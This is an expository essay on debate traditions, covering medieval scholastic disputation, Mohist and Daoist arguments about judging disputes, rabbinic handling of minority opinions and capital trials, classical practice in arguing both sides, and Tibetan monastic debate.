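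A delay before the determination made speed less important, because the master had time to think and look things up. In Aristotle's game, an answerer who thinks of the right counterexample an hour too late has already lost. A fourteenth-century preacher told a story in which the devil, disguised as a student, defeats the theologian Albert the Great with three arguments that Albert cannot understand. Albert paces his cell that night until a voice tells him the step he is missing, and he wins the next day.

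In an ordinary disputation, the master could avoid questions he did not want to answer. He could not do this in a *quodlibet*, a disputation "about anything at all", which masters could hold twice a year, in Advent and Lent. Outsiders could attend, and anyone in the audience could ask a question. People asked Aquinas whether a monk sins mortally by eating meat, whether perjury is worse than homicide, whether a seller must tell the buyer about a defect in the goods, and whether truth is stronger than wine, the king and woman. *Aquinas's Quodlibet XII, qu. 14* discusses the last of these questions.

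Chenu says that a questioner at a quodlibet might want the master's opinion, but might also be a rival hoping to make him contradict himself or take a position on a dangerous subject. Many masters never held a quodlibet, or held only one. Their reluctance suggests that choosing the question, as masters did in ordinary disputations, gave them an advantage.

### A short article by Aquinas

Thomas Aquinas (about 1225–1274), a Dominican friar who had studied under Albert, twice held a post teaching theology at Paris. He and other masters set out each question in a written unit called an *article*. Edwards's translation (1983) of Aquinas's *Quaestiones Quodlibetales* opens with a very short one. Pope Gregory the Great had written that Saint Benedict, the sixth-century monk, once saw the whole world in a vision. The question is whether Benedict also saw God's essence, or what God is in himself.

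The article begins with two arguments that he did. Aquinas answers them at the end, but they are easier to follow next to his replies:

| Argument that Benedict saw God's essence | Aquinas's reply |
|---|---|
| Gregory says that all creation becomes small to a soul that sees its Creator, and to see God is to see his essence | Gregory is making a comparison. If people who see God's essence find creation small, it is not surprising that Benedict, with the help of divine light, saw more than people usually do |
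| Gregory says that Benedict saw the world in the divine light, and this light is God himself | "God's light" can mean God or a light that comes from God, as in Psalm 36. Here it means a light that comes from God |

A contrary authority follows the two arguments. The Gospel of John says that no one has ever seen God (1:18), and a standard commentary adds that nobody living in mortal flesh can see his essence. Chenu warns that readers often mistake this part of an article, which begins "on the contrary", for the author's own view, although it only presents the other side.

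Aquinas then gives his solution in the body of the article, agreeing that Benedict did not see God's essence but allowing exceptions to the commentary's rule. A person could see God's essence if he were entirely dead to this life, or so cut off from his senses that he did not know whether he was in his body, as Saint Paul once was. Benedict was in neither state, because during the vision he called another person to come and look.

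### What a reader can check

Because Aquinas gives reasons for concluding that Benedict did not see God's essence, a student who disagrees can examine them. He can check in Gregory's book whether Benedict called the other person while the vision lasted, and ask whether calling someone proves that a man still has the use of his senses. He may also notice that the second reply depends on this argument about Benedict's senses, which Aquinas makes in the body of the article. The psalm shows that "light" can mean a light that comes from God, but Aquinas cites nothing in Gregory's words to show that it does here.

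Chenu observes that masters seldom rejected an objection outright. They usually drew a distinction, accepting the objection in one sense but not in another, which preserved whatever was true in it. But a clever master can find two senses in almost any word, so the reader should ask, as Vātsyāyana did about verbal quibbles, what in the context favours the sense the master chose.

Aquinas sometimes also criticises an argument for his own conclusion, which a debater who only wanted to win would leave alone. Another article in the same collection is about whether Christ has only one relation of sonship, to God the Father, or also a second, to his mother. One argument on the contrary side is that sonship makes someone a son, so since Christ is one son, he has only one sonship. Aquinas agrees that there is only one real relation of sonship in Christ, but says that this argument does not prove it,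 because one apple can have both a colour and a taste.

Suppose a master reaches the wrong answer, and one of the objections he has recorded is a sound argument for the right one. His reply to it must then contain a mistake. If each reader has a 30% chance of finding the mistake, and they read independently, the chance that at least one of ten readers finds it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Readers who all trained under the same master are less likely to find it, because they may share his blind spots. The requirement to reply doesn't help if nobody raised a good objection, because the master can then answer every objection correctly and still be wrong.

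### Disputing about whether and disputing about why

In Quodlibet IV (q. 9, a. 3), Aquinas considers whether a master should settle theological questions by authority or by reasons (translated in McPike 2019, *Aquinas on the use of reason vs. authority*). The opening argument is that he should use authority, because every science rests on its first principles and theology takes its own, the articles of faith, from authorities. The contrary argument is that reasons are better for refuting people who disagree.

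Aquinas answers that it depends on the purpose of the disputation. If the purpose is to remove doubt about *whether* something is so, the master should use authorities that the other side accepts. He should cite the Old Testament to Jews, and only the New Testament to Manicheans, who reject the Old. With Greek Christians, he may cite both Testaments and any later teachers they recognise. With people who accept no authority, he must rely on natural reason.

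A master who wants to teach students *why* something is true needs to give the underlying reasons. Aquinas says that a student who hears only authorities will be certain of the conclusion but will go away empty. In the village with the well, a neighbour who trusts the doctor can learn from her word alone that the water is dangerous, but he needs her reasons to judge whether the next well is dangerous too.

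This distinction is useful when choosing a judge, because someone who has to act may need only a verdict, whereas a student needs the explanation. But neither purpose leaves the answer entirely open. An opponent who loses to quotations from his own scriptures learns that his position conflicts with them, but, as with a Socratic refutation, he may still wonder which to give up. In the classroom, the master often knows the conclusion before he begins. When he asks whether God exists, the session can show that an argument for God's existence is bad, but he will not conclude that God does not exist.

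Novikoff quotes an anonymous tract from the early thirteenth century that makes a different distinction, between disputing for knowledge and disputing for exercise. In a dispute for exercise, the debaters pursue only what is true under a condition they have assumed, much as in an obligational game.

The article on authority and reasons is also harder to check than Aquinas's other articles, because he doesn't reply to the opening argument as he usually does. He says only that the reply is clear from what he has already said. It probably is, since he can grant that theology starts from authorities and still say that students need reasons, but the reader has to work this out.

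### What the master and the student stood to gain

The master judged a debate about his own thesis, and a student he was training defended it. He did not claim to be neutral (a later section discusses whether any judge can be). The procedure gave the objectors no turn to reply after his determination.

Rivals were the main protection against a self-serving judge, because they could attack his view in public. Chenu recounts that John Peckham, a Franciscan master, denounced Aquinas in pompous and inflated language before the assembled masters and bachelors for holding, with Aristotle, that a living thing has only one form. Such rivalry gives a master reason to prepare his replies carefully, but also to defend them when he should give way.

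A good performance could make a master famous. The chronicler Matthew Paris wrote that even the largest hall could hardly hold the students who came to hear Simon of Tournai in the late twelfth century. Others complained about Simon's pride. In the mid-thirteenth century, Haimeric de Vari, the university's own chancellor, compared disputing professors to fighting cocks. The encyclopedist Vincent of Beauvais claimed that hardly one disputant in many thousands was modest. These are complaints by moralists rather than counts of how many disputants were proud.

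The Huygens Institute's *Rhetoric and dialectic* explains that a formal public disputation was the last step to becoming a master, and that in disputations the presiding master decided who would respond and who would oppose. Because the respondent did not choose his side, a good defence was evidence of his skill but not of his beliefs. It was also not strong evidence for the thesis, because he would have defended the opposite if the master had told him to.

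### Conclusions that a master could not reach

Disputation allowed people to say things they could not safely teach. Stephen Langton, a Paris master who later became archbishop of Canterbury, held that a lecturer must not say there are "three omnipotents" in the Trinity, but that a disputant might, if he used "omnipotent" as an adjective. Objectors could also argue openly against accepted doctrines.

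The master who settled the question had less freedom. In 1241 the Paris masters themselves condemned several propositions, and Chenu thinks many Dominican professors were implicated. In 1272 the arts faculty told its members to refute any argument they met against the faith, or else declare it false or pass over it.

On 7 March 1277, Étienne Tempier, the bishop of Paris, condemned 219 propositions. He threatened to excommunicate anyone who had taught or listened to them unless they came forward within seven days. One of the propositions was that philosophers should dispute and determine every question that reason can dispute. Others were close to views defended by Aquinas, who had died three years earlier.

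When a master can safely reach only one conclusion, his reaching it is no evidence that it is true. His reasons may still be good, and a reader can assess them without trusting him, so a written determination is most valuable in such cases. The condemnation did not end all criticism. In the 1290s the theologian Godfrey of Fontaines used a quodlibet to consider whether the bishop at the time was sinning by leaving Tempier's list uncorrected.

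### Whether the written question is a record

Chenu says that a written disputed question represents the master's determination, which he or a listener wrote down, rather than the earlier session at which the respondent spoke. The objections therefore appear in the master's order and usually in his words. Some traces of the earlier session survive, including a few of the respondent's answers. The description of a Latin–English edition of Aquinas's *Disputed Questions on the Soul, on Spiritual Creatures, on the Virtues* calls these questions "considerably edited reports of school debates".

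The Huygens Institute notes that the disputation became a literary form that writers could use without holding a debate. Aquinas presents both sides himself in the articles that make up his *Summa theologiae*.

Readers can still check the replies after this editing, but they can't easily tell whether the objections are the best that anyone raised. If a master left out the one sound objection, he would also leave out the reply that contained his mistake. The ten readers with a 97% chance of finding that mistake would then have to think of the objection themselves. A fairer procedure would let the objectors approve the wording of their arguments before the master replied.

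### Empty wrangling

Critics complained about disputation long before it declined. In 1290 the future Pope Boniface VIII told the Paris masters that they were making their subject look foolish with frivolous questions. Pope John XXII repeated the charge in 1317. An anonymous thirteenth-century writer said that masters stayed up all night to solve quodlibet questions they would have done better to despise.

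Renaissance humanists went further and attacked disputation itself. The Spanish scholar Juan Luis Vives complained in 1531 that students disputed before, during and after dinner, in public and in private, and learned to quarrel before they learned to speak. According to Novikoff, the joke about how many angels can dance on the head of a pin also seems to date from after the Middle Ages.

*In Defense of Scholasticism* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2012) quotes John Locke (1632–1704) on "intricate disputes about unintelligible terms". Locke's criticism in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (4.7.11) is more precise. He says the schools made disputation the test of ability and gave the victory to whoever kept going longest, so the person who had the last word seemed to have the better argument. This is a strong criticism of disputation as an examination, which rewards a candidate for never running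 out of replies. It is weaker against a determination in which the master had to explain why each objection failed. But the master also had the last word, and students who heard no answer to him could easily assume that he had the better argument.

Recent historians view disputation more favorably. Weyers, in *La 'disputatio' à la Faculté des arts de Paris (1200-1350 environ)*, points out that it was a basic teaching method in medicine, law and the arts as well as theology, and that earlier scholars had neglected the arts faculty. Novikoff traces its influence on preaching, poetry and music, and sees it as a path to a deeper understanding of Christian truth as well as a public performance. Their work makes it hard to dismiss disputation as a theologians' pastime, but it does not show how often the masters were right. Disputation could have spread because it was entertaining or because students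 needed it to graduate.

Chenu, who admires Aquinas, gives perhaps the most damaging account of the decline. Scholars came to study their books instead of the things the books described. Knowing medicine meant knowing the *Canon* of the Persian physician Avicenna, not the human body, and when anatomists made new discoveries in the fifteenth century, doctors trained in this way resisted them. If nobody at a disputation had examined the inside of a body, a master could answer every objection drawn from Avicenna perfectly and still be wrong about anatomy.

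Universities held disputations into the eighteenth century. Doctoral candidates still defend a thesis against objections, but they now usually have to present some evidence of their own.

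## Reading the result and keeping the losing view

A scholastic master had to explain why each objection failed, but many debates end with only a winner. People who hear the result must then decide how much to believe the winning claim and what to do with the losing one. Philosophers in early China disagreed about how strongly a victory supports the winning claim. The rabbis of the Mishnah and the Talmud gave reasons for keeping opinions that had lost.

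### Winning as fitting the facts

The Mohists defined winning as fitting the thing, but applied this only to claims that contradict each other, such as "ox" and "non-ox" (Canon A74). If one person calls an animal an ox and the other calls it a horse, both may be wrong, since it could be a deer. Fraser (2012), in *Distinctions, judgment, and reasoning in classical Chinese thought*, translates the Mohists' comment on this case (B35) as saying that when both fail to win, it is not disputation at all.

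A debate over a badly framed question may also have no winner. Suppose two people dispute whether a mixed herd of oxen and horses is oxen (B67). One points to the oxen and the other to the horses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the dispute undecidable because their grounds are exactly parallel. An organiser can avoid this by asking about each animal separately, as Aristotle advised when one question combines several.

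To show that an animal is an ox, a debater compares it with a model ox, and has to choose the points of comparison carefully. Teeth and a tail are not enough, because horses have them too, and horns are a poor test because some cattle have none. The Mohists also had a rule of fairness that a debater may not demand from his opponent what his own case lacks. In "pulling", one of their standard techniques, a debater points to something his opponent has already accepted and asks how the present case differs. The Confucian philosopher Mencius did this to King Xuan, who had spared a frightened ox from sacrifice but did little for his people. The king agreed that anyone who can lift a great weight can also lift a feather. Mencius thought it easier to feel compassion for people than for an ox, so he asked how the king's own case was different. The Mohists warned that two cases may look alike for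 different reasons. The king could have replied that sparing one ox is much simpler than governing a state.

None of this affects who wins under the Mohist definition, since a debater who relies on horns still wins if the animal is an ox. So nobody can tell who has won just by listening to the debate.

### Zhuangzi's doubt about judges

The *Zhuangzi* is a Daoist collection named after a philosopher of the fourth century BCE. Its second chapter, *Discussion on Making All Things Equal*, contains an argument that no judge can settle a dispute:

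1. Suppose you and I argue, and you beat me. It does not follow that you are right.
2. One of us may be right, or both, or neither. We cannot tell which, so we look for a judge.
3. A judge who agrees with you cannot settle the matter, because she agrees with you already. The same is true of a judge who agrees with me.
4. A judge who agrees with both of us, or with neither, also has an opinion already, so she cannot settle it.
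5. So neither of us can know who is right, nor can the judge, and a further judge would be in the same position.

The first step is correct about ordinary victories. The Mohists could reject the fourth step for any properly framed dispute, because nobody can consistently accept both "ox" and "non-ox", or reject both. The third step matters most, and it overlooks a judge who has no opinion yet. If she looks at the animal and then agrees with you, her agreement results from her inquiry. A judge's opinion is a problem to the extent that she would have reached it whatever the animal was.

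Suppose the animal is equally likely to be an ox or not, and the judge rules that it is an ox:

| Judge | Rules "ox" if it is one | Rules "ox" if it is not | Chance that it is an ox, given her ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nearly made up her mind beforehand | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Decides by looking | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The judge who has nearly made up her mind is right more often about real oxen, but her ruling is almost worthless as evidence.

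A different argument in the same chapter is harder to answer. Things are alike in some respects and different in others, so people can classify them in many ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *School of Names* gives the example of draft horses, which someone could group with oxen, as draft animals, rather than with racehorses. If two debaters want the judge to use different standards, they need another judge to choose between the standards, and they may disagree about how that judge should choose. They can often stop this regress by agreeing beforehand what the answer is for. A farmer who needs something to pull a plough can ignore the difference between an ox and a draft horse. But in a dispute about what makes a life good, the debaters may be disagreeing about the purpose itself.

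The Mohists argued in Canon B35 that anyone who denies that disputation has winners must be wrong. The canon is brief, but we can fill in the reasoning. Someone who says that no disputation has a winner contradicts someone who says that some do, so exactly one of them is right. If the person who denies it were right, he would have won a disputation, which would make his claim false, so he must be wrong.

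The Mohist reply is a good argument against the view that neither side's claim ever fits the facts. Zhuangzi's argument about judges supports a weaker view, that nobody can settle whose claim fits. That could be true even if one side is always right, so the reply does not refute it. But a reader who accepts Zhuangzi's argument has let it settle a disputed question, which Zhuangzi says cannot happen. He may have seen this difficulty. Wang Ni, a character in the same chapter, answers "How would I know that?" when asked whether he knows what all things agree is right, and again when asked whether he knows that he doesn't know.

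Any reading of the canons is also less certain than it looks in translation. The Chinese text is corrupt, and in *A Critique of A. C. Graham's Reconstruction of the "Neo-Mohist Canons"*, Geaney finds problems in the framework most Western scholars have relied on.

### Xunzi and the white horse

Gongsun Long (about 320–250 BCE) was famous for arguing that a white horse is not a horse. In one argument, he says that if someone asks for a horse, you may bring a brown one, but if they ask for a white horse, you may not. If a white horse were a horse, he says, both requests would be for the same thing.

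The premises show only that the kind "white horse" is not identical to the kind "horse", but anyone would normally take the conclusion to mean that a white horse does not belong to the kind "horse". Classical Chinese uses the same form of sentence for both claims. The Confucian philosopher Xunzi, a younger contemporary, explained that some names are more general than others, so one animal can have both names without conflict.

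On another occasion, Gongsun Long argued that a man has three ears. Chinese nouns do not mark the plural, so he could count "ear" once in general, then the left ear and the right ear. His opponent, Kong Chuan, eventually had no reply. The next day Kong Chuan told their host that claiming three ears was very hard and wrong, while claiming two was easy and right, and asked which claim the host would follow. Kong Chuan had lost the debate, but his silence was poor evidence that a man has three ears, since everyone present could count two.

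Xunzi complained that clever disputers ignored the facts about right and wrong. He attacked Hui Shi, a government minister known for his paradoxes, for claims such as that mountains and abysses are level. He also objected that such investigations were useless to government and did not conform to ritual and righteousness. These objections are weaker, because a claim can be useless and still true. Another of Hui Shi's paradoxes was that something without thickness cannot accumulate and yet extends a thousand miles. This is useless to government, but it raises a real question about how points without size can make up a length.

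Xunzi still thought a gentleman had to engage in disputation because, in his view, the sage-kings were gone and the gentleman had neither the position to control wicked doctrines nor the punishments to forbid them (chapter 22). This suggests he would have preferred a ban. But his own account of general names helps explain what is wrong with the white horse argument, and later readers can test his account against that argument only because somebody preserved it.

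### Why the rabbis recorded losing opinions

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, includes many opinions that contradict its own rulings. In one passage, sages disagree about how much drawn water makes a ritual bath unfit (*Eduyot* 1:3). Hillel, a leading teacher of the first century BCE, says one hin, and his rival Shammai says nine kabs, which is three times as much. The other sages accept neither figure. They adopt a quarter of a hin after two labourers from the Dung Gate in Jerusalem testify that two earlier teachers had set that limit.

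The next three paragraphs give different reasons for recording opinions that lost:

- Hillel and Shammai did not insist on their views, and later generations should learn from them (1:4).
- A later court may prefer a minority opinion and rely on it (1:5).
- If someone claims to have inherited a tradition, others can tell him that it is only the rejected opinion of one man (1:6).

The last reason comes from Rabbi Judah. Posen Library's *Mishnah Eduyyot* contrasts it with the reason in 1:5 by saying that the Mishnah is "closed" if it records minority opinions to show that they were rejected, and "open" if later courts may adopt them. The same record can serve both purposes, because a judge can use it to find an old argument for a new case and to see that the argument is not settled law. It would serve both better if it always included the reasons for each opinion.

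Losing a vote can also give one person more reason to change his mind than another. Akavia ben Mehalalel refused to give up four opinions that most sages rejected, even when they offered him high office (*Eduyot* 5:6–7). On his deathbed, however, he told his son to give them up. Akavia had learned the opinions from a majority of his teachers, which he could set against the majority who rejected them, but his son had heard them only from Akavia.

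In a lawsuit, however, the rabbis forbade an outvoted judge to say after leaving the court that he had voted to acquit but his colleagues outnumbered him (*Sanhedrin* 3:7). A student of the law needs to know the arguments on both sides, but the loser of a lawsuit could use the judge's remark to start a quarrel with the other judges.

### Good opponents

According to the Mishnah, a dispute for the sake of heaven will endure, and one that is not will fail (*Avot* 5:17). Its examples are the dispute between Hillel and Shammai, which was for the sake of heaven, and the dispute of Korah, which was not. Korah led a revolt against Moses and Aaron in the desert, and the earth swallowed him up (Numbers 16). The distinction concerns motives, and Korah's case shows how hard it is to apply. He said that the whole congregation was holy and asked why Moses and Aaron set themselves above it, and an honest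 man could have made the same complaint. Unlike readers of the story, the people in the desert had to judge him before they knew how it ended.

The schools that followed Hillel and Shammai argued for three years over whose rulings were law (*Eruvin* 13b). In the Talmud's account, a heavenly voice then declared that both schools' rulings were the words of the living God, but that the law followed the school of Hillel. Its members deserved this because they were kind and modest, taught their opponents' opinions as well as their own, and stated those opinions first.

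This explanation gives debaters a reason to learn the other side's case, and people who do so are more likely to find their own mistakes. But considerate people can be wrong, and the voice did not say that the school of Shammai was mistaken. The Mohists would have insisted that only one of two contradictory rulings could fit, but a community that has to act may need to choose one even if it cannot say which is true.

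The story of the oven of Akhnai separates truth from decision more sharply (*Bava Metzia* 59b). Rabbi Eliezer ruled that an oven made of separate rings with sand between them could not become impure. His colleagues disagreed, and when his arguments failed to persuade them, he called on a carob tree, a stream and the walls of the study house to prove him right. The tree moved, the stream ran backwards and the walls began to lean. Finally a heavenly voice declared that the law was always as he said. Rabbi Joshua replied with a quotation from Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven," and the majority prevailed.

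The moving tree has no bearing on the oven, and the sages were right to ignore it. The heavenly voice is relevant, because within the story it comes from the author of the law. Rabbi Eliezer therefore seems to lose although he is right. The majority rule decides what people must do, so the vote is not evidence that he was wrong. Medieval commentators asked why the rabbis rejected a heavenly voice here but accepted one in favour of Hillel's school. One answer was that Hillel's school already had the majority.

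The sages then burned everything Rabbi Eliezer had declared pure and banned him from their company. The Talmud preserved his opinion, but his colleagues could no longer argue with him.

Rabbi Yohanan, a teacher in third-century Palestine, lost his best opponent in a similar way (*Bava Metzia* 84a). He and his study partner Resh Lakish, a former bandit, disagreed about when swords and knives count as finished. Yohanan remarked that a robber knows his trade. Resh Lakish was hurt, they quarrelled, and he fell ill and died. The other rabbis sent Yohanan a new partner, who found a text to support everything Yohanan said. Yohanan complained that he did not need anyone to tell him he was right. He said that Resh Lakish used to raise twenty-four objections to each statement, and that answering them helped him understand the law better. By his account he could answer every objection, so he valued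 them even though they did not change his mind.

### Leaning towards acquittal

The rabbis wanted capital trials to include an argument for the accused, even if nobody had one ready. The Mishnah requires twenty-three judges for a capital case and three for a case about money. In Herbert Danby's translation, *Tractate Sanhedrin* (1919), the court must begin with the case for acquittal. A majority of one is enough to acquit, but a conviction needs a majority of two (4:1). A student who has an argument for acquittal may join the judges and present it, but a student who wants to argue for conviction must keep silent (5:4). The judges can acquit on the same day but must wait until the next day to convict.

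To see what the extra vote does, suppose each judge is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The Mishnah calls for more judges after a vote of 12 to 11 for conviction (5:5), but for simplicity we can treat that vote as an acquittal.

| Votes needed to convict | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 23 | 16% | 16% |
| 13 of 23 | 8% | 29% |

The extra vote halves the number of innocent people who die, but lets many more guilty people go free. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to execute an innocent person than to free a guilty one. The rabbis did not always think it was worse. Normally nobody could reopen an acquittal to argue for guilt, but the rabbis reversed the rule for someone who enticed others to worship idols, according to a passage in the Steinsaltz Center's edition of the Talmud.

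The figures in the table depend on the judges thinking for themselves. If the other judges all copied the most senior one, the court would be no more accurate than he was and would convict 40% of innocent people. In capital cases, the most junior judges therefore speak first (4:2), before they hear what the senior judges think.

Rav Kahana, a Babylonian rabbi, added that if all the judges vote to convict, the court must acquit (*Sanhedrin* 17a). The Talmud explains that the verdict is delayed overnight so that someone can find an argument for the accused, and judges who have all voted to convict will not find one. Feldman, in *The Many Lessons of Justice Scalia's Favorite Gemara*, calls the rule shocking and says it badly needs reinterpretation.

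A unanimous vote can be a bad sign. Suppose that in one trial in a hundred, fear of a mob makes every judge convict regardless of the evidence. If the judges are otherwise right 60% of the time, they will almost never all agree without that fear, so fear of the mob will have caused nearly every unanimous conviction. But if the evidence is so clear that each judge is otherwise right 95% of the time, and half of the accused are guilty, about 97% of unanimous convictions will be correct. Rav Kahana's rule will then free people whose guilt is obvious. It would be safer to appoint someone to argue for the accused and keep the verdict if he fails.

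The rabbis did look for judges who could do this. On the same page, Rav says that nobody should sit on the high court unless he can prove from the Torah that a creeping thing is pure, although the Torah plainly calls it impure. Rav's own proof is that a snake kills, and so creates more impurity, yet is pure, so a creeping thing that does not kill should be pure too. The Talmud rejects this because a thorn can also kill, and thorns have no bearing on the question. The skill resembles Gongsun Long's, but a judge who has it may notice a defence that his colleagues have missed.

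It is doubtful whether any court followed these procedures. The Soncino Babylonian Talmud's *Sanhedrin* takes the traditional view that the higher courts it describes administered justice late in the Second Temple period, which ended in 70 CE. The Mishnah dates from more than a century later, and Rav Kahana is later still. The Talmud says that the high court ceased to exist after the Temple was destroyed. Josephus and the Gospels, which are closer to that period, describe councils under a high priest or king that were not much like the Mishnah's court. Beth Berkowitz, in *Execution and Invention* (2006), reads the rabbis' laws of execution as a way of building up their authority when they had no power to execute anyone.

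The rabbis also discussed the death penalty as something outside their own experience (*Makkot* 1:10). Rabbi Tarfon and Rabbi Akiva said that if they had been on the high court, nobody would ever have been put to death. Rabban Simeon ben Gamaliel replied that they would have increased the number of murderers in Israel.

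## Training debaters by arguing both sides

Rav wanted judges who could argue that a creeping thing is pure, although the Torah calls it impure. Teachers in several traditions have trained this ability by making students argue for a claim and then against it, or attack it one day and defend it the next. Plato and al-Ghazālī feared that practice in adversarial debate corrupts people, while Oruç and colleagues expect it to teach patience. Researchers have recently begun to measure its effects.

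### Opposed speeches in Greece

The sophist Protagoras was the first to say that there are two opposed arguments about everything, according to Diogenes Laertius, an ancient biographer of the philosophers (9.51). Protagoras's collection of such arguments is lost. In Plato's *Protagoras* (318e–319a), he claims to teach good judgement in running a household and a city. Practice in arguing both sides would suit that aim, since a citizen in the Athenian assembly had to vote after hearing speakers on both sides. Aristotle thought people were right to resent Protagoras's promise to make the weaker argument the stronger (*Rhetoric* 1402a), and Plato suspected that antilogic (setting opposed arguments against each other) easily became eristic (arguing to win).

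The *Dissoi Logoi* ("Contrasting Arguments"), a short anonymous text from about the end of the fifth century BCE, shows what arguing both sides looked like. It opens with a dispute among educated Greeks about whether good and bad are the same or different. The author first argues that they are the same, because illness is bad for the patient but good for the doctor. He then argues that they are different, because otherwise anyone who had done his parents good would also have done them harm.

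The two arguments do not really address each other, because one event can help the doctor and hurt the patient without "good" and "bad" meaning the same. A student who had to write both speeches would be more likely to notice this than one who wrote only the speech he liked. According to a recent edition of the *Dissoi Logoi* with commentary, most scholars since 1979 have taken the text for a sophist's lecture notes. If they are right, we have the teacher's examples but not whatever he told the class about them.

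Antiphon's *Tetralogies* contain speeches for both sides of three imaginary homicide cases, two for the prosecution and two for the defence in each. Scholars dispute whether the Athenian orator Antiphon wrote them. In the second case, a youth practising with a javelin kills a boy who runs into its path. Both sides agree on these facts. The boy's father says that the thrower killed him, and the thrower's father replies that his son threw when and where he was supposed to, so the boy's own mistake caused his death. More witnesses would not help, because the dispute is about blame, and a student who writes all four speeches can hardly miss that. The author gives no verdict and does not state his purpose, but he probably meant the speeches as models for people who would have to speak in court.

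### Carneades and Cicero

In 155 BCE, Athens sent three philosophers to Rome to contest a fine. One of them, Carneades, was head of the Academy, Plato's old school, whose members now denied that anyone could be certain of anything. He gave a speech defending justice, and the next day he gave one against it. In the second speech, he argued that people make laws for their own advantage, which is why laws differ from place to place. He said that if the Romans wanted to be just, they would have to give back everything they had conquered and return to living in huts. He also argued that a shipwrecked man who sees a weaker man holding the only plank would be unjust to take it but foolish to leave it.

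The Roman statesman Cato wanted the Senate to deal with the embassy quickly, so that the philosophers could go home and young Romans could listen to their laws and magistrates again (Plutarch, *Cato the Elder* 22). Carneades had ended with the case against justice. But according to Lactantius, the Christian writer who preserves much of what we know about the speeches, Carneades wanted to show that the defenders of justice had no secure arguments for it, though he did not think justice itself deserved blame. Giving the defence himself made this a fairer test of those arguments, provided he defended justice as well as he could.

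The details are uncertain because Lactantius was summarising Cicero's *Republic*, which was written about a century after the embassy and survives only in part. Cicero reversed the order, having one character, Philus, reluctantly attack justice before another defends it.

Cicero favours arguing both sides of every question because he thinks it is the only way to discover what is most probable and the best exercise in speaking (*Tusculan Disputations* 2.9). The first reason follows from his Academic view of knowledge. If nobody can be certain, the best anyone can do is compare the strength of the opposing cases, which requires hearing both. The second reason would hold even if the exercise brought nobody closer to the truth, and a student may well improve as a speaker without improving as a judge.

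In *De oratore* (2.102), Cicero has the advocate Antonius describe a way of practising both skills. After a client leaves, Antonius plays himself, his opponent and the judge in turn, as impartially as he can. Antiphon's students had no judge to play. Antonius still does this to win the case, but he has to ask whether his argument is convincing as well as whether he can make it.

### Tibetan monastic debate

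Tibetan monks practise attack and defence for much longer than any Greek or Roman student did. *Inter-brain Synchronization in the Practice of Tibetan Monastic Debate* (van Vugt, Pollock and colleagues, 2020) describes the routine at Sera Jey, a monastery in southern India with more than 1,800 monks. The monks memorise a philosophical text, then debate it in pairs for about five hours a day, at least 250 days a year. Many train for sixteen years, and about a fifth continue for another six to ten for advanced degrees. A monk who completes the long course can earn the title of *geshe*. Candidates for the highest rank traditionally sat as defenders before monks of the great monasteries at the New Year prayer festival in Lhasa, and could face questions on any part of the curriculum.

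The defender sits on the ground and must keep his position consistent. The challenger stands over him and tries to show that it is not. Most of the challenger's statements take the form "it follows that X is Y, because X is Z", and the defender has four standard replies:

| Reply | What the defender means |
|---|---|
| I accept | X is Y |
| Why? | You have given no reason, and I want one |
| The reason is not established | X is not Z |
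| There is no pervasion | Not everything that is Z is Y |

Beginners practise on simple claims about colours. Suppose the defender holds that every colour is red:

1. The challenger says it follows that the colour of a white conch shell is red. The defender asks why.
2. The challenger says that it is a colour. The defender cannot say that there is no pervasion, because he would be admitting that some colours are not red. He says that the reason is not established.
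3. The challenger says it follows that the conch's colour is a colour, because it is white. The defender can't sensibly deny this, so he accepts.
4. The challenger repeats that it follows that the conch's colour is red, because it is a colour. The defender has now granted the reason, and his own thesis supplies the pervasion. He accepts.
5. The challenger says it follows that the conch's colour is not white, because it is red. If the defender accepts, he contradicts what he granted in step 3.

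The challenger shouts *tsha!* to mark the contradiction. The defender can escape only by going back and saying that there is no pervasion, meaning that not every colour is red, and this gives up his thesis.

The challenger claps and stamps his foot as he finishes each statement, to signal that the defender should reply. Monks say that drawing back the right hand also represents lifting beings out of suffering. Monks told van Vugt and colleagues that debates can include teasing and insults, and that a debater who gets angry can no longer think clearly.

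The defender's four replies are more informative than the yes or no of Aristotle's game, because they show whether he disputes a fact about the conch or a general rule about colours. But none of them lets him say that he doesn't know, as Burley's answerer could. The challenger may draw conclusions he doesn't believe, so his victory, like a Socratic refutation, shows only that the defender's answers are inconsistent. Because monks take both roles, each learns how it feels to lose to an argument he might have used himself.

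### Inquiry or orthodoxy

Georges Dreyfus, a scholar of religion who spent fifteen years in Tibetan monasteries and became a geshe, argues in *The Sound of Two Hands Clapping* (2003) that debate can be real inquiry. He accepts that many monks use it mainly to absorb their school's doctrines, and that no one can openly reject the most basic ones. Within these limits, a student may attack almost any position, including those in his monastery's textbooks.

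The anthropologist Michael Lempert is more interested in what debate does to the monks. In *Discipline and Debate* (2012), based on fieldwork in India, he describes it as one of the harsh practices, along with reprimands and corporal punishment, that a monastery uses to shape its members. The defender speaks for the tradition and has to stay composed while the challenger taunts him. Lempert also describes reformers in exile, including the Dalai Lama, who present Buddhism in terms of reason and individual autonomy and are uneasy about this harshness.

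Dreyfus and Lempert can both be right, since a public ritual may uphold the tradition and still leave a monk with private doubts that he later investigates. The rules that van Vugt and colleagues report favour orthodoxy in one respect, because a defender has to be consistent with the canonical texts as well as with himself. This makes a true claim that contradicts the texts hard to defend. A good way to test whether the debates serve inquiry would be to see what happens to a monk who keeps winning with a conclusion that his textbook rejects.

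### The brains of debating monks

Van Vugt and colleagues recorded the electrical brain activity of both monks in each debate. After an exploratory study with about thirteen beginners and thirteen experienced monks, they ran a larger one with about fifty in each group and 54 recorded debates, all about *bodhicitta*, the altruistic wish for enlightenment. The "beginners" in the larger study had already trained for an average of 5.3 years, because less experienced monks had not yet studied the topic. The experienced monks had trained for an average of 16.1 years.

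In both studies, slow theta waves over the front of the head became stronger as a debate went on. Researchers often associate these waves with sustained attention. In the exploratory study, the rise was steeper among experienced monks, but in the larger study this difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.058).

The researchers also found that alpha waves in the two monks' brains were more closely synchronised when they agreed than when they disagreed. The evidence was negligible in the exploratory study and very strong in the larger one. However, other monks judged when the debaters agreed, partly by guessing the debaters' thoughts. Only about half of the moments the original observer marked fell within a period that at least one later rater identified. An apparent link between a monk's rising theta waves and his synchrony with his partner disappeared in the larger study.

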